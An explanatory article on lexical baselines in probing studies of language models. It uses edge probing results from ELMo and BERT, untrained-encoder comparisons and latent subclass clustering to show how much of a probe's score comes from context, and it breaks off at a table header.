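# Lexical baselines in probing studies: telling what a model takes from context from what it takes from the word itself

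## Probes, word types and the embedding layer

A lexical baseline measures how well a probe can predict a property of text from the words alone, without sentence context. Language models represent text as vectors, long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they separate nouns from verbs or subjects from objects. Since about 2015, researchers have tested for such distinctions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal vectors to predict a property of the text. If a probe predicts the property well on new sentences, the vectors carry information about it. However, much of this information may come with the word itself. For example, anyone who guesses that "table" is a noun will usually be right without looking at the sentence. To get the lexical baseline, researchers train and test the same probe on vectors that carry no sentence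 context, then compare its score with the score on the model's full vectors.

### How a probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the parts of the procedure. A researcher runs a sentence *x* through a model *f* and records the vector that layer *l* produces for each word. Human annotators have already marked the property of interest in the same sentences, and their answer for each word is its gold label. The probe learns a mapping from vectors to labels on one portion of the sentences, and the researcher scores it on another. The model is "frozen" in that its own weights stay as they were. A common choice is the linear probe, which multiplies a vector *h* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a vector *b*, and converts the result into a probability for each label:

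P(label | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here softmax is a function that rescales any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*.

Part of speech is usually the first property researchers probe. Probing it requires distinguishing a word type, an entry in the vocabulary, from a word token, one occurrence of that entry in a sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", which together have seven tokens and five types. "Love" is a noun in both, though it is the subject of the first and the object of the second. "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A method that uses only the word type must give both tokens of "blind" the same tag, so it will get at least one wrong.

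The same limit applies to a non-contextual embedding, a vector that is identical for every occurrence of a word. GloVe, a widely used set of such vectors, is built from statistics on which words appear near each other in a large body of text. A contextual embedding is the vector a model computes for a token after processing the surrounding text, so the two tokens of "blind" receive different vectors. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) showed the difference with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe include "games", "played", "players" and "football", a mixture of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport. The paper also tested ELMo, its own language model, which processes each sentence both forwards and backwards. With ELMo, the nearest match for "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder was another sporting "play", and the nearest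 match in a sentence about Broadway was a theatrical one.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

The ELMo paper also reported that a linear probe on the model's first contextual layer gave the correct part of speech for 97.3% of tokens in a standard collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Peters and colleagues argued that a linear classifier adds little capacity, so the score directly tests the vectors. The score does show that a simple classifier can recover part of speech from ELMo's vectors. But the contextual vector for "table" still contains a good deal of information about the word itself, and a probe that identifies the word and assigns its usual tag will score well without using the rest of the sentence. This often works in English because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, words are not very ambiguous with respect to part of speech.

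A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov gives the invented example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Nor can any lexical baseline show whether the model uses what the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a model's vectors and found that the model did not need some of them, such as phrase markers, to predict words, even though a probe could extract them.

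In work on large language models, it is still unclear how much of a probe's performance comes from the words themselves and how much from their context. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers that used only counts of words and word pairs nearly matched probes at detecting malicious requests, but in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier built on word statistics did significantly worse than the probe.

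### A worked example

Suppose a test text has 100 tokens. A lookup table, with no vectors or neural network, gives every occurrence of a word type the tag that type had most often in the training text. It tags 90 tokens correctly. Its ten errors are words like "blind" in their less common role and words that never occurred in the training text. A probe on contextual embeddings tags 97 correctly. Since the table gets 90 without using context, only the 7-token improvement can be credited to context.

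Those 7 points are the score gap, the contextual probe's score minus the baseline's. The same result can also be stated as a share of the baseline's errors:

score gap = 97 − 90 = 7 points

share of errors removed = (97 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 70%

The denominator in the second line is the headroom, the distance between the baseline's score and the best attainable score. Taking 100 as the best attainable score is a simplification, since annotators make mistakes and some cases are doubtful. If the real ceiling were 98, the same 7 points would be seven eighths of the headroom. Context seems hardly to matter when the gain is given as 7 points, and to matter a great deal when it is given as 70% of the headroom. Both figures are accurate, because few tokens need context for their tag and the contextual probe corrects most of the errors that the word list makes.

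The invented numbers are close to real ones. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, built such a table from Wall Street Journal text and compared it with probes on several of their own networks. They tested part of speech, with 45 tags, and a harder task, CCG supertagging, in which each word receives one of 1,327 tags that describe how it combines with the words around it. The results below show the percentage of tokens tagged correctly. The second and fourth rows come from the same language model, trained on 15 million sentences.

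| Source of the prediction | Part of speech | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 71.6 |
| Trained model, embedding layer | 90.6 | 72.0 |
| Untrained encoder, best layer | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| Trained model, best layer | 97.0 | 93.1 |

The gap over the lookup table is 7.1 points for part of speech and 21.5 for supertags, but the shares of errors removed are much closer, at about 70% and 76%. Differences in absolute gap between tasks therefore partly reflect how many errors the baseline made on each. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which introduced edge probing, gives both measures for part of speech in ELMo, a gain of 6.3 points and a 66% reduction in errors.

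### Three different baselines

Probing studies use several baselines, and each accounts for a different source of success.

- The majority-class baseline gives every token the commonest label, and so measures what uneven label frequencies are worth on their own.
- The untrained encoder has the model's architecture but random weights, so it mixes in context without having learned anything.
- The lexical baseline uses the trained model's vectors for words, with no sentence context mixed in.

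A probe can benefit from label frequencies even when its input is noise. *Probing with Noise* (2022) therefore recommends training a probe on randomly generated vectors, since such a probe can use only the distribution of classes.

The untrained encoder's score of 93.8% is more surprising, because more than half of the 7.1-point gap appears in a network that has never processed any training text. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the random network's vectors preserve the identities of neighbouring words, and that a probe with plenty of labelled examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Two checks support this explanation. Untrained networks did better than trained ones when the task was to name a neighbouring word. And when they cut the labelled data to 1%, the untrained encoder's contextual layers fell to 74.5% at best on part of speech, below the lookup table's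 81.8%, while the best trained model still reached 94.8%. A score gap over a lexical baseline therefore shows that context helps the probe, but showing that the model has learned to use context usefully also requires a comparison with an untrained encoder or something like it.

Before 2019, researchers used these comparisons inconsistently. Belinkov cites majority-class and static-embedding baselines in 2017 work on machine translation, but the ELMo paper compared its tagging scores only with those of other contextual models and specialised taggers, and included no non-contextual baseline. Tenney and colleagues then ran the lexical baseline for every model and every task.

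### Why the baseline comes from the same model

Researchers normally use the model's own embedding layer as the lexical baseline, though any set of non-contextual vectors could serve, most obviously GloVe. The embedding layer (the input layer, or layer 0) supplies a vector for each unit of text before any information passes between words. Researchers prefer it because a comparison should change one thing at a time, and the embedding layer shares its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into units) with the layers above it and comes from the same training run on the same text.

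GloVe differs from BERT in its training corpus, tokeniser and vector size. The version of GloVe that Tenney and colleagues used was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and has 300 numbers per word. BERT, which Google researchers trained to fill in missing words, learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and its smaller version has 768 numbers per vector. Larger vectors give a probe more weights, so it can memorise more. For 45 tags, a linear probe has 34,560 weights in *W* with 768 numbers per vector and 13,500 with 300. If BERT's score exceeded GloVe's, some of the difference could come from the corpus, the tokeniser or the extra weights.

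The part-of-speech scores in the same study show the size of the distortion. The probe scored 96.7 on the full ELMo vectors, 90.4 on ELMo's own layer 0 and 85.7 on GloVe. The gap is 6.3 points with layer 0 as the baseline. It would have been 11.0 with GloVe, but nearly five of those points would not have come from the sentence context.

Even a baseline from the same model can differ in vector size from the representation it is compared with. One of the BERT set-ups joined the top layer's vector to the embedding, giving 1,536 numbers compared with the baseline's 768. Tenney and colleagues reduced this mismatch by having the probe first compress every vector to 256 numbers.

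### What the embedding layer contains

When labels are plentiful, layer 0 of Zhang and Bowman's whole-word networks is little more than a lookup table of words. Random vectors, one per word, did about as well as a table that assigns each word a label, and trained vectors did barely better. Zhang and Bowman describe the table as an upper bound for the embedding layer, but it was not one with 1% of the labels, when the table scored 81.8% and the embedding layer of their best language model scored 89.7%. Training on raw text had evidently given similar vectors to words used in similar ways, so the probe could extend what it learned from common words to words missing from its small labelled set.

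Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, found results consistent with this in named-entity and sentiment tasks, using classifiers larger than a probe. BERT's advantage over random vectors was greater on text with many unseen words, but its advantage over GloVe hardly changed. Help with unfamiliar words therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, which non-contextual vectors can also provide, and comparing BERT only with a lookup-table baseline would lead researchers to wrongly attribute that help to context.

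ELMo's layer 0 is further from word identity because the model computes it from spelling. A word's letters pass through 2,048 filters that respond to short character sequences, and further layers reduce the result to 512 numbers. Every string of letters therefore gets a vector, even a word that never occurred in training, and a probe can classify an unfamiliar word ending in "-ly" as an adverb without any context.

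In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) used analogies to test what character-based embedding layers encode. Some analogies were grammatical (bird is to birds as goat is to goats) and others were about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway). The embedding layer of a four-layer relative of ELMo solved 74.2% of the grammatical analogies and 11.5% of the meaning analogies, while GloVe solved 77.9% and 79.2%. A vector that recorded only which one-, two- and three-letter sequences a word contains solved 72.3% and 0.5%. Peters and colleagues concluded that the layer encodes word form and little meaning. This is too strong as a general rule, since the embedding layer of a Transformer model in the same comparison solved 48.8% of the meaning analogies.

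BERT's layer 0 holds vectors for word pieces. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the model a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones. For example, *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) shows "lossless" split into "loss" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. A probe that labels whole words must therefore combine the vectors of a split word's pieces. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, average the vectors when they probe RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, while Tenney and colleagues train the probe to weight the pieces.

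When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, an ending such as "##less" strongly suggests that the word is an adjective, which gives the baseline information about word form. But the vector for "loss" is the same whether the piece stands alone or begins "lossless", and the contextual layers are the first to relate the pieces to each other. For rare words, some of the score gap may therefore come from the model putting the word back together, without using the rest of the sentence.

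BERT also adds a position vector and a vector marking which of two input segments the piece belongs to before the first contextual layer. Only the piece's own vector is the same at every occurrence. A study that uses the sum of all three as layer 0 therefore gives its baseline some information about the word's position in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues instead used the learned piece embeddings.

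## The 2019 edge probing study, task by task

Tenney and colleagues wanted to know what contextual embeddings encode that ordinary word vectors do not. They ran the lexical baseline for four models on ten datasets, and later researchers reused the tasks and the baseline.

They called the method edge probing. Linguists often draw the structure of a sentence as a graph, in which labelled lines, or edges, connect words and phrases. In edge probing, the probe labels each edge separately. An edge either connects two spans, which are runs of consecutive words, or attaches a label to a single span. This gives tasks as different as part-of-speech tagging and coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) the same format, so one probe design can handle them all.

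### From vectors to a label

In the semantic role task, for the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", the probe receives the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and must predict that the ice cream is the thing eaten. Annotators have already marked where each span begins and ends, so the probe only has to supply the label. This makes the task easier than full parsing, so the scores are not comparable with those of parsers.

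The probe begins by compressing each word's vector *e* to 256 numbers, using one matrix for the first span and another for the second:

*v* = *Ae* + *b*

It then combines the words of a span into one vector by attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights the probe learns:

*r* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where the weights *a*ᵢ = softmax(*w* · *v*ᵢ) sum to one over the span

In "strawberry ice cream", for instance, the probe could learn to put most of the weight on "cream". Finally, a two-layer neural network takes the pooled vectors of both spans and produces a separate probability for each label, so an edge can have several labels at once, which some tasks require.

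The probe pools only the words inside the given spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence must reach it through their contextual embeddings.

Tenney and colleagues scored every task with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the gold labels that the probe finds). A perfect score is 100.

### The tasks

Five of the tasks use OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated English text. The others use smaller collections.

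| Task | What the probe receives | Example | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | One word | "brand": noun | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | One phrase | "is a global brand": verb phrase | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | A word and the word it depends on | "atmosphere", "fun": subject | 49 | 204,000 |
| Entities | One name | "Disney": organisation | 18 | 128,000 |
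| Semantic roles | A verb and one of its arguments | "pushed", "Mary": the one who pushes | 66 | 599,000 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | Two phrases | "Disney", "it": same thing | 2 | 248,000 |
| Coreference, Winograd | A pronoun and a candidate | "they", "audiences": different things | 2 | 1,800 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | A verb and the main word of an argument | "endorsed", "it": aware | 18 | 7,600 |
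| Proto-roles, SPR2 | As in SPR1 | As in SPR1 | 20 | 4,900 |
| Relations | Two nouns | "burst", "pressure": effect and cause | 19 | 6,900 |

Proto-roles break a semantic role down into properties. The semantic role task is to identify who did the pushing, while the proto-role task is to decide whether that person was aware of it, or whether the thing pushed changed state. In the Winograd examples, the grammar leaves a pronoun ambiguous, so a reader has to work out from the meaning of the sentence what the pronoun refers to.

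### The models and their baselines

The lexical baseline for ELMo, BERT and GPT was each model's embedding layer. GPT is a 12-layer model that OpenAI trained on books to predict the next word. The fourth model, CoVe, is the part of an English-to-German translation system that processes the English sentence. It takes GloVe vectors as input, so those vectors were its baseline.

The contextual input always included the baseline's vectors as well. CoVe's output came joined to the GloVe vector, while for ELMo the probe learned how to weight the three layers in a sum:

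*e* = γ(*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂)

Here *h*₀ is the layer 0 vector, the weights *s* sum to one, and γ scales the result. Tenney and colleagues tried both methods on GPT and BERT. A weighted sum of all layers beat joining the embedding to the top layer by 1 to 3 points on average, and they attributed the gain to useful information in the middle layers. The BERT-large scores below use the weighted sum.

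A model's gain over its baseline is a poor way to rank models, because the baselines differ. Averaged over the ten datasets, CoVe gained 9.0 points and ELMo gained 9.1, but CoVe finished at 78.1 and ELMo at 84.4. On constituents, CoVe gained more than ELMo (25.4 points against 15.4) only because its GloVe baseline scored 56.1 while ELMo's layer 0 scored 69.1, and CoVe still finished three points behind.

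### Scores with and without context

The next table gives the lexical baseline's F1 score, then the full model's. "Errors removed" is the gap between the two scores divided by the baseline's distance from 100. This is a rough measure because F1 is not a direct count of errors. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown because of rounding.

| Task | ELMo | Gap | Errors removed | BERT-large | Gap | Errors removed |
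|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 → 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% | 88.1 → 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 → 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% | 69.0 → 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 → 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% | 80.2 → 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Entities | 92.0 → 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% | 91.8 → 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 → 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% | 76.5 → 92.3 | 15.8 | 67% |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.3 → 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% | 75.7 → 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
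| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 → 53.5 | −0.8 | none | 53.0 → 61.4 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 → 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% | 79.6 → 85.8 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 → 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% | 81.6 → 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Relations | 55.7 → 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% | 56.2 → 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

Measured in points, ELMo's gain is largest on relations, followed by semantic roles and constituents, with part of speech sixth. When the tasks are ranked by the share of errors ELMo removes, dependencies come first and part of speech second, while relations drop to a tie with constituents.

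Some of the small gaps are hard to tell from zero. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point for the proto-role scores, which is as large as ELMo's whole gain on SPR2. For Winograd they are ±3 points. With BERT-large they widen to ±6, because its training runs scored from the mid-50s to the high 60s. On the other tasks the intervals are ±0.5 points or less.

### What kind of context helps

When a model outperforms the lexical baseline, the gain could come from nearby words or distant ones, and from what the model learned or from its architecture alone. Tenney and colleagues added further baselines for ELMo to separate these possibilities.

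One baseline kept ELMo's trained layer 0 but replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which mix vectors without favouring any direction. This network scored well above the lexical baseline, though the learned weights still accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total improvement.

The results behind that average differ widely between tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reran seven of the tasks with the same kind of untrained ELMo and measured each layer's accuracy separately. The last column below gives the untrained layer's gain over layer 0 as a share of the trained layer's gain.

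| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share reached untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

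The shares average 47%, noticeably more than the 2019 figure allows for an untrained network. The two studies used different scores and training losses, which may explain part of the difference. The untrained layer did best on tasks where the probe usually receives single words, and worst where it often receives whole phrases. This is probably because random mixing mainly gives the probe information about which words are nearby, which helps less when the probe already has every word of a phrase.

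Zhang and Bowman had found that untrained networks lose their advantage when labelled data are scarce, and Voita and Titov designed their measure to take this into account. In one version, they trained the probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed to encode the labels of each next portion, so a probe that learns slowly scores badly. By this measure, the untrained layer's gain in compression was less than half the trained layer's on all seven tasks.

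Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attributed the untrained encoders' high scores to the tests. They calculated that a probe could answer 97% of test items for part of speech in Wall Street Journal text, 45% for constituents and 3% for relations by remembering labels from training. The part-of-speech figure must be too high, because Zhang and Bowman's lookup table tagged only 89.9% of such text correctly. It may instead be the share of words that had the right tag at least once in training.

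When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items, BERT's part-of-speech accuracy fell from about 97% to 84%, while an untrained BERT's fell from about 83% to 49%. Training matters more on the harder items that remained. But their untrained BERT, unlike the untrained ELMo, also had random embeddings, so it could have scored poorly because it lacked what the embedding layer had learned about words as well as what the layers above had learned about context.

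#### Neighbouring words

To see how much of ELMo's gain over the lexical baseline came from nearby words, Tenney and colleagues replaced the baseline probe's compression step with a convolution, a layer that computes each word's vector from the word and its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the probe closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over tasks. With two on each side, it closed 79% and matched ELMo on constituents.

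Most of the gain thus requires no more than two words on either side. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) found a similar result by limiting the context given to BERT itself. Accuracy at inferring a word's semantic class improved most with the first few words of context, such as two or four on each side.

The convolution shows how well a probe can do using only nearby words, but not that ELMo relies on the same words. The convolution learned from the task's labels, while ELMo's weights stayed frozen. ELMo could reach the same correct answer by using a distant word where the convolution used a nearby one.

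On coreference, proto-roles and non-core semantic roles, such as purpose and cause, the window fell further short of ELMo. Tenney and colleagues inferred that ELMo's improvements on these tasks, though small, come largely from more distant words. They also found direct evidence of long-range information when they sorted the dependency task's test examples by the distance between the two words. Scores for the window and the untrained encoder dropped quickly as the distance grew, while full ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight positions further apart. Most dependencies are short, so this advantage has little effect on the average score.

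#### Keywords

Context helped more on relations than on any other task, which was puzzling because the task requires reasoning about meaning. Tenney and colleagues suspected that keywords were enough to identify many relations, as "caused" is for a cause-and-effect relation. They extended the lexical baseline with a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order. This captured more than 70% of ELMo's 22.1-point gain on relations. It captured 20% to 50% of the gain on entities, depending on the model, and much less on the other tasks.

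So the largest gap in the study is mostly evidence that ELMo's vectors for two nouns also contain information about other words in the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raised the same worry about probes in general and studied it using the prediction of neighbouring words.

#### Layer by layer

In a follow-up on BERT, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, divided the score gap among the layers. They trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top, and credited each layer with the improvement it brought:

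Δ(layer *l*) = score with layers 0 to *l* − score with layers 0 to *l* − 1

The gains from adding each layer, from layer 1 to the top, sum to the score gap between the lexical baseline and the full model. On many tasks, the largest gains came in the first seven of BERT-large's 24 layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to shortcuts that let a probe guess the easy cases from shallow statistics. On average, part of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

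Individual sentences could follow a different order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to organisation (the team) only after the probes had identified Toronto as what the player "smoked", a correction that no lexical baseline can make.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) extended the comparison to a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, again with layer 0 as the starting point.

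### Does context help syntax more than meaning?

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual embeddings improve on non-contextual ones mainly in syntactic tasks, and suggested that the contextual ones encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. Whether the scores support this depends on how one measures the gain and which datasets one includes.

Researchers still use the suite, and *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) classes part of speech, constituents and dependencies as syntactic and everything else as semantic. On that division, ELMo gained an average of 11.8 points on the syntactic tasks and 7.9 on the semantic ones. The contrast is sharper in relative terms, with ELMo removing 62% of errors on the syntactic tasks and 31% on the semantic ones. The difference therefore doesn't seem to be due to high baselines, even though they limit the points a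 task can gain (one that starts at 82 has little room to improve). The syntactic average also includes part of speech, which had one of the highest baselines.

The semantic average, however, depends heavily on proto-roles and Winograd, the least reliable datasets in the suite. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* (2019) found that results on the small proto-role datasets are highly sensitive to a network's random starting weights. The best attainable score is also uncertain. According to *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (2018), a single annotator rated all of SPR1 on a five-point scale, and SPR2 averages two ratings for each item. If annotator disagreement capped SPR2 scores at 90, ELMo's one-point gain would be 13% of the possible improvement instead of 6%.

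Only six of the datasets have more than 100,000 training examples. ELMo removed 62% of errors on the three syntactic tasks in this group and 47% on the other three, which are entities, semantic roles and OntoNotes coreference. BERT-large removed 70% and 63%.

Most of that narrowing comes from coreference, which Tenney and colleagues had used as their example of a semantic task where context helps little. BERT-large gained 15.7 points on coreference, almost twice ELMo's 8.7 and slightly more than its own gain on dependencies. ELMo's small gain was therefore due at least partly to its own limitations, which a larger model trained differently largely overcame.

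The input to the baseline also differs between tasks. For part of speech, the probe receives one word, so the baseline measures what that word reveals. For constituents, it receives every word of the phrase, which Tenney, Das and Pavlick call a bag of word-piece embeddings. A phrase containing "is", "a", "global" and "brand" is probably a verb phrase, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The baseline doesn't capture the order of those words, because a weighted average is the same in any order. Some of the 15.4-point gap on constituents may therefore come from word order inside the phrase, and the study has no baseline that separates this effect from that of the surrounding sentence. For dependencies, the probe receives a pair of words, and "atmosphere" with "fun" already suggests a subject.

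Including the lexical vectors in the contextual input also makes the gap harder to interpret. The probe can always use the word's lexical vector, so the full score should never be lower than the baseline, apart from noise and imperfect training. The gap therefore measures what context adds to the word, not how much the contextual layers encode, because information that the word also supplies doesn't raise the score. Suppose ELMo's upper layers encode that whoever endorses a strategy is aware of doing so. If the probe can already infer awareness from "endorsed", the gap will be zero, however clearly those layers represent it. Baselines of about 80 suggest that proto-role properties are often predictable from the verb, so the small gaps there are only weak evidence that contextual embeddings lack semantic information.

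Semantic roles offer a fairer comparison, because core and non-core roles come from the same sentences and have similar baselines. Core roles identify the main participants, such as who pushed and who was pushed, and depend closely on syntax. ELMo raised the score on them from 73.6 to 92.6, removing 72% of errors. On non-core roles, such as purpose, cause and negation, it raised the score from 75.4 to 84.1, removing 36% of errors. BERT-large removed 77% of errors on core roles and 43% on non-core roles. A high baseline cannot explain this difference, but some of it may arise because there are only 6 core roles and 21 non-core ones, and because the probe had more than twice as many core examples to learn from.

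Behavioral tests, which don't use probes, show a similar pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in Transformer models. On a benchmark that checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for most phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers and the reference of pronouns. The probing studies in the review showed no comparable difference between phenomena, but the review recorded only whether each study had recovered the information, which is too coarse a measure to detect a difference in score gaps.

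Recent work on larger models has moved from comparing the amounts of syntactic and semantic information to locating each kind. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) averaged DeepSeek-V3's vectors for sentences that share a structure and, separately, for sentences that share a meaning. Subtracting these averages showed that both kinds of information are present and partly separable, and that they are distributed differently across the layers.

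## Label categories found without labels, and whether they need context

A supervised probe can find only the categories that annotators have defined. When Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on 18 types of named entity, its score measured how well the vectors separate those types, but the vectors might separate more readily into other categories. In clustering, an algorithm groups similar vectors without any labels, and researchers then look at what each group has in common. However, the groups tend to follow whatever varies most in the vectors, which is often the identity of the word.

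Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, combined the two approaches. Their probe is trained only on a yes/no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but it has to sort the phrases it accepts into classes that aren't defined in advance. Some of these classes matched familiar categories, such as people and dates. When they replaced BERT's contextual embeddings with its embedding layer, almost no such classes appeared. They concluded that contextual embeddings produce richer categories, closer to the gold labels. Their scores mostly support this, but they don't show that the categories depend on context, because the probe on the embedding layer failed to learn even the yes/no distinction in three of the four main tasks.

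### How the probe forms classes

Michael and colleagues call the method latent subclass learning. An ordinary yes/no probe computes one score *z* for an input vector *x* and converts it into a probability with the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). The new probe computes *N* scores, one for each hidden class, and combines them:

P(yes | *x*) = σ(log Σ exp(*W*ᵢ*x*))

Here *W*ᵢ holds the weights for class *i*, and the sum runs over all the classes (32 in the experiments). Because σ(log *S*) equals *S* / (1 + *S*), the formula describes an ordinary classifier with 33 classes, in which "no" has a fixed score of 0 and the other 32 all count as "yes".

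Three classes are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a phrase gets the scores 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so:

P(yes) = 8.76 / (1 + 8.76) ≈ 0.90

Dividing each exponential by 8.76 gives the phrase's hidden-class shares, which are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first share is the largest, so the phrase goes into the first class. All phrases in the same class form an induced cluster.

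If the first two scores changed places, the phrase would move to the second class, but the probability of "yes" would still be 0.90. The yes/no labels therefore don't favor one class over another. If most phrases for people end up in one class and most phrases for dates in another, the separation must come from a difference in the vectors.

Michael and colleagues made the yes/no tasks from edge probing datasets by adding as many negative examples as positive ones where possible. For entities, the negatives were random noun phrases that are not entities; for constituents, random runs of words that do not form a phrase; for dependencies, random pairs of words with no direct link; and for semantic roles, nearby verbs and arguments that do not belong together. The rest of the probe followed edge probing. They kept the probe's one hidden layer nearly as small as the yes/no task allowed, and acknowledged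 that this may limit the structure that can appear.

### Two penalties against useless clusters

With the yes/no loss alone, the probe could put every phrase into a single class. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training loss. Both use entropy, *H*, which is 0 when one class has the whole share and log *N* when all *N* classes have equal shares:

batch penalty = log *N* − *H*(mean of *C*(*x*))

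instance penalty = mean of *H*(*C*(*x*))

*C*(*x*) is the hidden-class shares of one input, and the means are over a batch, the group of examples the probe processes in one training step. The batch penalty is low when the batch as a whole uses the classes evenly, and the instance penalty is low when each input belongs clearly to one class.

Each penalty has a useless solution if it acts alone. The batch penalty falls to zero when every phrase has a share of 1/32 in every class, which groups nothing. The instance penalty falls to zero when every phrase goes wholly into the same class. Together they favour many distinct clusters, and the full loss is:

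loss = yes/no loss + α × batch penalty + β × instance penalty

Michael and colleagues set both α and β to 1.5. With equal weights, the two penalties add up to a constant minus the mutual information between input and class, so minimizing their sum makes the class as informative as possible about the input.

These weights are large. The natural logarithm of 32 is 3.47, so each penalty can add as much as 5.2 to the loss, while answering every yes/no question with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. Training can therefore lower the total loss by making the clusters clearer or more varied, even if the probe becomes somewhat less accurate on the yes/no task.

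### Measuring the clusters

Michael and colleagues used four measures, which they applied only to examples whose correct answer is "yes".

Diversity is the effective number of clusters, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the cluster sizes. Four clusters of equal size give a diversity of 4, and two clusters holding 92% and 8% of the phrases give about 1.3.

Uncertainty is the effective number of classes a phrase is divided among, averaged over phrases. The phrase in the worked example, with shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, has an uncertainty of 1.7. The lowest possible value is 1, when every phrase belongs wholly to one class.

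B-cubed compares the clusters with gold labels. For each phrase, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same gold label, and recall is the share of all phrases with that label that are in its cluster. Averaging over phrases gives overall precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

B-cubed F1 can be misleadingly high for a clustering that separates nothing. For example, if six of ten phrases are people and four are dates, a single cluster containing all ten has a recall of 1 and a precision of (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52, so its F1 is 0.68. If the people are instead split into two clusters of three and the dates into two clusters of two, precision rises to 1 because no cluster mixes people with dates, but recall falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The single cluster scores slightly higher, although it does not separate people from dates at all.

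The last measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (normalised PMI), does not have this problem. For two gold labels *a* and *b*, it is:

nPMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] / −log P(*a*, *b*)

P(*a*, *b*) reflects how often the two labels occur in the same cluster. Normalised PMI is 1 if they occur only together, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts. In a perfect clustering, every label scores 1 with itself and −1 with all the others. If all the data falls in a single cluster, every pair scores 0. However, normalised PMI hardly changes when one gold category is spread over many clusters, so Michael and colleagues used it alongside the other measures.

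The following results, for BERT-large on named entities, show what the two penalties do.

| Penalties | Diversity | Uncertainty | F1 | Yes/no accuracy |
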